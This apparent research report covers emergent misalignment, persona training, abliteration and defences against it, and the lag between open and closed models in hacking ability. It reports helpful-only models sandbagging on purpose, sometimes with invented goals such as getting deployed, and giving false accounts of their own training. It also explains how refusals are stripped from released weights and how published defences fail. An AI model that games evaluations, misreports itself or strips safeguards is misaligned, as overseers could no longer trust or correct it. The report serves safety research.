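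The absence of refusals did not by itself make GPT-4o generally malicious. OpenAI has a helpful-only version of the model that never learned to refuse. It scored 7% on a measure of misalignment, and its bad answers were confined to a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training.

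The team broke GPT-4o's activations into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that grew stronger after the bad training. They steered the model with the 1,000 most likely candidates to find which affected its behaviour. They call the most powerful one the toxic persona. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it was active on jailbreaks that ask a model to take on a persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed the bad behaviour.

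Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned many characters during pre-training, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice strengthens those characters because they make bad advice more likely, and their other habits come with them. Some rough numbers show how this could work. Suppose that a model puts a weight of 0.99 on an assistant, who gives dangerous car advice 1% of the time, and 0.01 on a villain, who gives it 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example of dangerous advice raises the villain's weight to

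(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

and a second raises it to about 0.99. Neither example mentioned robbing a bank, but the villain has views on that as well. Real training doesn't apply Bayes' rule, and Wang and colleagues used thousands of examples, so the sums illustrate only the logic.

The default character also weakens. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that weakened most after the bad training. The one that weakened most is normally most active on the marker that opens each assistant answer, and strengthening it makes answers clear, neutral and practical. Restoring this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent. OpenAI speculates that learning any new persona involves suppressing the default one. If that is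 right, these models had moved away from their assistant character in much the sense that the Assistant Axis measures.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Bad training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception and weakened those for the assistant's identity. Strengthening a single feature raised misalignment in a well-behaved model to as much as 62%. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), removing the persona direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its broad misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. So that direction accounts for about half of the effect in that model.

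Other researchers doubt that these models have acquired an evil persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test question lay from the training examples in the original model's activations. The closer a question was, the more evil the answer after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. Rewriting the training examples in a different format with the same content, such as turning advice into code, roughly halved the effect. Four models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent link with distance, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69.

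This is good evidence against a complete switch of character. It doesn't rule out a partial one, in which the model takes on the new character mainly when a conversation resembles what it trained on. The comparison is also between a trained persona and a prompted one, which might differ in this respect even if both are real.

The damage may extend to the model's ability to play any character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each, in the role of 100 different people, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before this training, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Across four families of models, a measure of how repeatable answers were in the same role also fell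 by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code.

Much of the harm to role-play therefore came from fine-tuning, regardless of the code used. Insecure code increased the harm in every model family, while general knowledge showed no clear decline. Costa and Vicente argue that emergent misalignment partly involves the model failing to keep its characters apart. One sign is that most of the misaligned models still rated care and fairness highly when answering as themselves, while models playing an openly toxic character did not.

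Both accounts could be partly right, since the label covers various changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates could differ sharply in which kinds had increased.

Emergent misalignment also seems to leave many refusals in place. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to a standard set of openly harmful requests showed no strong change. The evidence for this is a brief remark about a single model. If it holds more widely, a model's character can become harmful while its refusals remain. Abliteration can have the opposite effect, removing refusals from a model that stays cheerful.

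The unintended change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues brought the misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues found that apparent recoveries can depend on superficial details such as answer length. Nobody could rely for long on a character that a little narrow training can change, so anyone who wants a particular persona has to train for it directly.

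### Installing a persona on purpose

Companies call this work character training and publish little about how they do it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They applied it to three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion), and gave each one 11 personas in turn. Most were harmless, such as the sarcastic, poetic and loving personas, but one was malicious and hid bad advice behind a helpful manner.

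The process begins with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution, for example, includes a statement that it isn't afraid to tease people gently. A larger model, given the constitution, answers a set of prompts in character, and the small model answers the same prompts in its usual way. Training on these pairs makes the small model more likely to answer in the new character and less likely to answer in its old one.

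In the last stage, the small model is trained on 12,000 transcripts that it generates itself. These consist of 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides as the same character. This training is meant to fill in details that the ten statements leave out. For instance, a relaxed version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

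Maiya and colleagues used a forced choice to measure the result without asking the models to describe themselves. They gave the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to answer a prompt using one of them without saying which. A second model judged which trait it had picked. After 25,000 answers, the team could rank the traits by how often each was chosen over another, much as chess ratings rank players. The three original models, each from a different company, had rather different rankings, with an average correlation of 0.44. After training for the loving persona, the rankings were much more alike, with an average correlation of 0.87.

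The new characters were also hard to remove. The team used eight different wordings to tell the models to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves, then had a classifier guess the persona from each answer. Models given a persona through a system prompt often went back to being the generic assistant. Personas created by steering the activations persisted better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and trained personas persisted best overall.

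In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. The classifier's score for recognising the right persona, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the self-generated transcripts, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84, so that stage seems worthwhile.

A model can be given a new character and keep its refusals. When someone asked where to buy steroids, all the versions of Llama in the example declined. The original replied that it couldn't help, the sarcastic version joked about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and suggested legal supplements, and the poetic version wrote about rivers carving stone.

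The training usually had little effect on general ability, although Qwen lost about seven points on a test of avoiding common falsehoods even with the two benevolent personas that the team tested. The malicious persona lost more:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School science (ARC) | Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 → 53.9 | 59.2 → 41.9 | 45.9 → 34.1 |
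| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.1 → 73.5 | 59.0 → 52.7 | 54.7 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 → 56.8 | 59.0 → 49.3 | 43.9 → 35.8 |

Maiya and colleagues think the persona may cause this, since its constitution calls for plausible advice that misleads. The scores may therefore reflect the model's willingness to give right answers more than its ability to find them. Either way, few criminals would want a model that sabotages its own user.

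All three models are small, so these results don't show how firmly a persona would hold in a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The same language model also supplied the sample answers and judged which traits had won. The researchers call for larger models and human raters.

### A character that approves of complying

Character training can also teach a model to comply with every request. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* presents a constitution for a model that helps with everything and regards this as its proper role. The paper adapts Maiya and colleagues' approach to three models larger than those in the earlier study. One version of the training adds questions and answers about the constitution to ordinary anti-refusal training. A second version also includes synthetic documents generated from the constitution.

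Compared with plain anti-refusal training, both versions reduced misalignment and regret, and the models became better at refusing when a system prompt asked them to. Without such an instruction, they still complied with harmful requests at a high rate. When asked how they felt about a harmful answer, the models trained on synthetic documents rarely expressed regret and usually denied having feelings or ethical qualms. The researchers looked for hidden triggers that would bring the misalignment back and found none that did so consistently.

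The models still had some faults. They often validated delusions, although their training included material meant to prevent it. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a break-up and then asked about something else, many helpful-only models answered the question without expressing sympathy, which the ordinary versions almost always did. When asked about their training, the models trained on synthetic documents often said they had received the ordinary kind, which teaches a model to be harmless as well as helpful.

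Training on the synthetic documents produced the most coherent character, but it also made models sandbag, or underperform on purpose, significantly more than both the ordinary models and the other helpful-only ones. The models trained on the documents occasionally sandbagged even when nobody had given them a goal, and their reasoning then included invented goals, such as getting deployed.

### What a misuser needs

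There is very little direct evidence of what misusers want from a model's character. The WXXI News report describes one exchange on a cybercrime forum in which a user asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. The first user was asking for a model that would follow instructions, and Heretic only removes refusals.

Compliance is probably enough for most purposes. Someone who wants malicious code or a set of instructions can ignore the model's voice. If the model later expresses regret, the user already has the answer. The model's tendency to ignore system prompts that call for refusals doesn't matter to someone who would never write one.

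Some faults of stripped models could hinder people who misuse them. A model that agrees with everything will praise a plan that can't work instead of pointing out the flaw. But Hunter fears that such encouragement could push a lonely person towards violence. The same flattery might make an attack both more likely and less competent.

A dependable character matters more in long or automated work. A fraudster who wants a model to keep up a false identity over weeks of messages needs it to stay in role when the victim asks whether they are talking to a machine. Maiya and colleagues found that system prompts alone produce personas that break easily, and harmful fine-tuning may make role-play less consistent. Someone who leaves a model to carry out a long task needs it to perform as well as it can throughout, without sandbagging. For jobs like these, character training could be worth the extra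 effort, and people with some technical skill can follow the published recipe.

Even then, most misusers probably do not need a villainous character. They want a patient, organised assistant that is honest with its user, and the developer has already trained one. That assistant is more useful to the person who removed its refusals if the rest of its character remains stable.

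## Can released weights be made to keep their safety training?

The developer of an open-weight model has to build in any protection before release. After that, an attacker can study the weights for as long as they like, try every known method, and start again from the original file if an attempt ruins the model. The operator of a closed service can fix a weakness once someone finds it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

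Researchers have still tried to make safety training last in released models. If they succeeded, changing a released model's behaviour would no longer be easy, and the first step of the argument would fail. Some train the model so that later fine-tuning fails or backfires. Others rearrange its refusals so that abliteration can't find or remove them. A third group offers a different kind of protection by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

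### Training that resists further training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model for a few steps on harmful examples, measures how strongly the copy now prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will still refuse more often. A second training goal preserves the model's behaviour on harmless requests. The researchers described TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered.

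SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), lets the attack go ahead but makes it damage the model. Training relies on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary tasks. A step of size η against g_h changes the error on ordinary tasks by about

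−η ⟨g_h, g_b⟩

SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful examples (g_h) and ordinary tasks (g_b) point in roughly opposite directions, so fine-tuning on harmful examples raises the error on ordinary tasks. In a toy model with two weights, suppose g_h = (2, 1) and g_b = (−1, −1), so ⟨g_h, g_b⟩ = −3. A fine-tuning step of size 0.1 then lowers the error on harmful examples by about 0.5 but raises the error on ordinary tasks by about 0.3. After enough steps, the attacker should have a model that complies with harmful requests but no longer works. The researchers report that SEAM was effective against a range of fine-tuning attacks. They leave open whether someone could design an attack that trains for one harmful task while protecting the model's other abilities.

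Both methods assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two attacks that need no training at all, abliteration and supplying the opening words of an answer. Across several models and collections of harmful requests, the attacks succeeded in 16% to 96% of cases against TAR and SEAM. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, abliteration changed the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer as follows:

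| Collection of requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM made little difference once the attacker used abliteration. TAR did better, but its figures are uncertain. The paper gives the attack success rate on HarmBench after abliteration as 33% in one place and 77% in another, and in a separate experiment with the same Llama model the rate on BeaverTails was 83%. Kuo and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of 96 variants of the edit produced a harmful answer, which overstates what one edit can do. But ten variants, chosen in advance for their success on other requests, reached on average 85% of the success rate of all 96.

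TAR also lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 68.0 to 47.4, when guessing would get about 25. Few developers would release a model in that state. Neither SEAM nor TAR worked well against the fine-tuning it was meant to stop. In Kuo and colleagues' test, fine-tuning succeeded 76.6% of the time on the undefended model, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR.

They think these defences fail because they suppress harmful behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. Their partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%. On Llama, TAR and ART together reduced the success rate of fine-tuning to 43% and that of abliteration to 67%, so someone using abliteration would still get answers to most harmful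 questions.

### Spreading, hiding and rebuilding refusals

Several defences try to make the refusal direction, which abliteration estimates and removes, less useful or harder to find.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) starts from the fact that most refusals are short and similar. The researchers trained three small models to give longer refusals, with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a brief ethical reason. The added length is meant to spread the refusal signal over many more words. After abliteration, the models still refused 90.9% to 96.7% of harmful requests. Young, who compares defences in his study of newer models, reports that refusals in the unprotected versions dropped by 70% to 80%.

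Other researchers train a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing, so that it learns to refuse without it. Young cites two methods of this kind. One, ReFAT, cut the success rate of such attacks on a Llama model from 53% to 10%, and the other cut it by about 95%.

Developers can also hide the refusal direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaced the activations that lead to refusal with random stand-ins, or aliases, and altered the later layers so that the aliases would still trigger refusal. Abliteration lowered an unprotected Gemma 2 model's refusal score from 7.1 to −16.0 and the protected model's from 7.2 to −1.3, where a higher score means a stronger tendency to refuse. The protection also lowered the Gemma model's score on school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%, though a Llama model lost very little. Truong points out that the method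 is useless once the unprotected weights are public, since an attacker can use those instead.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that abliteration measures. They define how separable the two kinds of request are along the refusal direction as

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances, which measure how widely the positions scatter. If the averages are 8 and 2 and both variances are 1, then d = 36/2 = 18, and the direction is easy to estimate. If the averages are 5.2 and 4.8 and both variances are 4, then d = 0.16/8 = 0.02, and the two groups almost completely overlap. INSEP trains the model to lower d while giving the same refusals and the same helpful answers as before. The model then has to produce its refusals in some way that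 doesn't depend on the direction an attacker would remove.

The team at J.P. Morgan also ran the broadest test so far of defences against abliteration. They applied seven defences to eight models with between one and 14 billion weights, and attacked each one in five ways, four of which edit the weights. They scored the results as

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × (share of general knowledge kept)

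where every quantity runs from 0 to 1. Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, directness the share that address the question, and over-refusal the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Harm alone is a poor measure of a defence, because a model can become less harmful by becoming less useful. On a Qwen model with seven billion weights, Truong's aliases reduced average harm from 0.50 to 0.06, but only about half of the model's answers addressed the question, and it kept about 85% of its general knowledge score. Its overall score was therefore about 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85 = 0.42, below the undefended model's 0.47. Another defence made a small Llama model almost harmless, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests.

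Averaged over the eight models, INSEP scored 0.80, the next best defence scored 0.56, and using no defence scored 0.47. ReFAT, despite its reported success, averaged 0.39 and did worse than no defence on five models. Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least one model. Part of the gap may come from the researchers' use of each defence's published settings. When they searched for better settings on the Qwen model, the best of the other defences reached 0.76, compared with INSEP's 0.86.

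INSEP is the strongest evidence here that developers can make refusals harder to remove, but the team that designed it also tested it. Their attacks mostly used prompts that overlapped with INSEP's training material, and they didn't test an attacker who runs a new search for a direction in the defended model. They also left out harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. Someone with the weights can use either method, so if a defence only blocks abliteration, they can fine-tune the model instead. The researchers say that INSEP makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that they fail.

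### Are newer models harder to strip?

Ordinary safety training may have improved enough to make refusals more durable without any special defence. Heretic's developer, whose program automates abliteration, has said that recent models often resist the standard edit. He offers a newer method, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which doesn't look for a refusal direction, so defences that hide or blur that direction may be less effective against it.

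Young tested the claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. He removed refusals from all ten with three or four direction-based methods and with ARA, giving every attempt the same search budget and the same limit on how far the edit could change the model's behaviour on harmless requests. An automatic judge, WildGuard, then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused. Only 44 of these prompts matched, exactly or nearly, ones in the dataset that he had used to choose the edits. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points:

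| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) → Qwen 3.8 (27B) | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) → Gemma 4 (31B) | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 (32B) → Olmo 3.1 (32B) | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) → Qwen 3.5 (4B) | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The change ranged from −1 to +37 points for direction-based edits and from −26 to +34 for ARA. Some newer models also refused more before editing, and in the two Qwen pairs that difference was about as large as the whole direction-based increase. OLMo is the clearest case of greater resistance. Its original models hardly differed, but direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer one. ARA removed refusals about equally well from both.

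Most of these numbers could change considerably if someone repeated the study. Young ran each method only once on each of the larger models. He ran everything twice on the small Qwen pair, where refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points in the second run and the 14.2-point difference after ARA disappeared. Nobody has checked WildGuard's verdicts on edited models against human ones. The results also depended on the prompts. The Gemma increase after direction-based edits came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled himself. On the public prompts, the newer Gemma kept fewer refusals than the older one.

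The most telling result for misuse is a side comparison with stripped versions that other people had already published. Young's best edit of Olmo 3.1 still refused 10.8% of the harmful prompts, compared with 0.7% for a public version. For Qwen 3.8, the figures were 14.0% and 1.4%. The public versions had drifted further from the originals on harmless text, but their average scores on five ability tests were within a point of the originals'. These two models therefore seemed resistant partly because Young's procedure did not go as far as it could have.

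### Leaving the knowledge out

Hardening is meant to preserve a model's disposition to refuse dangerous questions, but it leaves the model able to answer them. Developers can instead intervene in pre-training, before the model learns the answers.

Some work on pre-training still tries to shape the model's disposition. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of a small model (1.7 billion weights) whose developers had filtered out unsafe text, rewritten some of it as cautionary material, labelled harmful passages or added examples of refusals. After an edit that suppressed refusals, the version with only filtered and rewritten text began answering many of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. The version that combined all four measures lost the fewest refusals. The test used only 50 harmful prompts,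 and the edit may have been weak, since it had no effect on Qwen 3.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) targeted models' knowledge instead. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents. The strictest version dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training text. In a milder version, they used a second model to identify harmless documents among those flagged in the last stage of training, and kept them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

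The researchers tested the models with harmless questions about virology and related subjects, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the missing material back by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted relearning it, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

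This is a far better result than any hardening method achieved against fine-tuning, but the models were small and performed well below the best models of their size, and the questions measured factual recall, not the ability to make a weapon. A group with the right texts and more computing power could also train for longer than the researchers did.

A simpler way around the filter is to give the model the missing information. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the passage could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. The model could still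 help a novice who has the papers but can't understand them.

Filtering training data limits what a model knows, whatever its character. Someone could remove a filtered model's refusals, or train it to help eagerly with misuse, and it would know no more virology than before. So even the best results in *Deep Ignorance* don't show that released weights can keep a persona. The first step of the argument stands, but changing the model's character helps a misuser much less on the filtered subject. Several large developers have mentioned filtering their own training data, but as of August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues had found none that gave precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

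The approach suits knowledge that is rare, specialised and of little use to most people, but it is poorly suited to fraud and hacking, where the dangerous skills are also useful ones. Finding a flaw in a program is the same task whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Young cites a study in which stripped coding models complied with requests to plant security flaws in software, though model size limited how often they succeeded. A developer could remove that ability only by making the model worse at programming. Similarly, a model never trained on scam emails could probably still write one by imitating how a bank writes to its customers.

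## Do people who misuse AI need a closed model?

The ease of stripping open-weight models of their original character matters only if the models can do what a misuser wants. The second step of the argument is that a determined misuser can get weights good enough for the purpose. Whether that is true depends on how capable open models are and how hard they are to run. Records of misuse give some idea of whether offenders settle for open models in practice.

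### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually describe the gap between open and closed models as a lag. They find the first closed model that scored about as well as a given open model on some test, and count the months between the two releases. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the lag on an index that combines many tests into one scale and is maintained by their employer, the research group Epoch AI. Between January and May 2026, the best open models were four months behind on average. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

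Hacking is the dangerous ability on which researchers have compared open and closed models most closely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a longer test, an attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the longer test less weight because it has only a few such networks, and warns that the results are not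 evidence about abilities other than hacking.

Several others have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which campaigns for open models. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of Epoch AI's index limited to hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares benchmark scores up to December.

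| Who measured it | Date | What they compared | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Benchmark scores | 93 days |

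These figures suggest that open models lag further behind on hacking than on general ability, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the reverse for GLM-5.2. It judged the model about as capable overall as a closed model released six months earlier, and about as capable at hacking as one released four months earlier. Raschka's figure of 93 days is the newest and shortest, but it applies only to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Another open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

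The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to a measured lag of four months, the real lag would be closer to seven or eight. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

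A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every T months and open models are L months behind, the best closed models can complete tasks 2^(L/T) times as long. In the Lyptus study, T (since 2024) and L were both 5.7 months, so the best closed models could complete tasks twice as long. The best closed models it tested succeeded half the time at tasks that take a human expert about three hours, so an open model 5.7 months behind would succeed half the time at tasks that take about an hour and a half. Someone misusing the open model would have to do more of the work themselves or break it into smaller pieces.

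### Two open models tested closely

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test on the simulated company network from AISI's own study. The network has about 20 machines, and breaking through it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable US models reached step 28.5.

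Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. But a misuser can try again. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. AISI estimated the cost of a full-length run with GLM-5.2 at $46, so repeating an attack needn't be expensive. A real target would be harder to attack, since the simulated network had no defenders and failed attempts set off no alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has initial access.

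Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. ExploitBench tests this on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 didn't fully succeed on any of the flaws, which would have meant being able to run any code on the target. The most capable models fully succeeded on 20 of them on average.

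This comparison exaggerates what a misuser gives up by choosing the open model. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but someone with an ordinary account has to work around them. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks even with its safeguards in place.

Within weeks, the gap in writing exploits looked much smaller. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had announced in April and released only to selected defenders. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in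 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (also reported in Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In an internal Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 failed every task.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous, but theirs isn't the only such finding. The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, in 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and got its best result so far for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of the attacks at least once and refused none. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in public code, the model used code it remembered in about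 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Some of its apparent skill at finding flaws may therefore come from familiarity with the software, which would help less against a target's private code.

Anthropic also tested how much protection GLM-5.3's refusals offered, according to ITmedia's Japanese article *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026). The model took part in harmful work 64% of the time when a user falsely claimed to be running a security exercise, and an abliterated version took part every time. The abliteration took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost about $4,400, far more than the few dollars Arditi and colleagues needed for a model with 70 billion weights, but still within reach of a small criminal business. It reduced refusals to between 2% and 12% on three standard collections of harmful requests. The model kept its scientific ability and lost only a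 few percent on some of the hacking tests.

### What a few months' lead is worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. If defenders can use a capable closed model before attackers can use an equally capable open one, they can look for flaws and fix them first. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview for this reason. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders with access found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

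Whether the lead is long enough depends on how quickly defenders act. Suppose that they take F months to find a flaw with the new closed model, P months to write a fix and I months to install it, and that open models are L months behind. The system is then exposed for

max(0, F + P + I − L)

months. With a lag of five months, a company that needs one month to find the flaw, one to fix it and two to install the fix is safe with a month to spare. A hospital that takes eight months to install the same fix is exposed for 1 + 1 + 8 − 5 = 5 months.

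Attackers can start sooner when a fix is published, because it shows them where the flaw is. Turning a known flaw into a working attack is generally easier than finding an unknown one, so an older model may be good enough. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and was triggered by a single click. In such cases, the defenders' better model may help attackers, since it produces more fixes for them to read.

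Closed models' lead over open ones helps defenders most when they are competing with attackers to find the same flaws. Many kinds of misuse involve no such competition. People can't install a software update that stops them from being deceived by a convincing message from a fake bank, and a server that nobody has updated for three years remains vulnerable however good the latest closed model is. The skill these tasks require stays roughly constant, so once open models reach that level, better closed models make little difference to the offender.

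### What it takes to run one

Most estimates of the lag are based on the largest open models, which run in data centres. Few misusers could run these models at home. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips. Mozilla's recommended set-up has 64 or more chips of this general kind. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single GPU was 23 points below it.

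Someone with a good home computer is therefore much further behind than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records the group's August 2025 estimate that models small enough for such computers match the best closed models within a year or less. That lag is a real handicap in the hardest attacks, where every month matters. But a year-old frontier model is still capable, and it may be good enough for fraud or routine hacking.

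People who need a larger model can rent servers to run it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes how members of criminal forums run GLM and DeepSeek models on rented servers, where no AI provider checks requests or bans accounts. One reseller, CloseRouter, offered GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from Z.ai itself. At that price, CloseRouter was probably not paying the normal cost of running the model.

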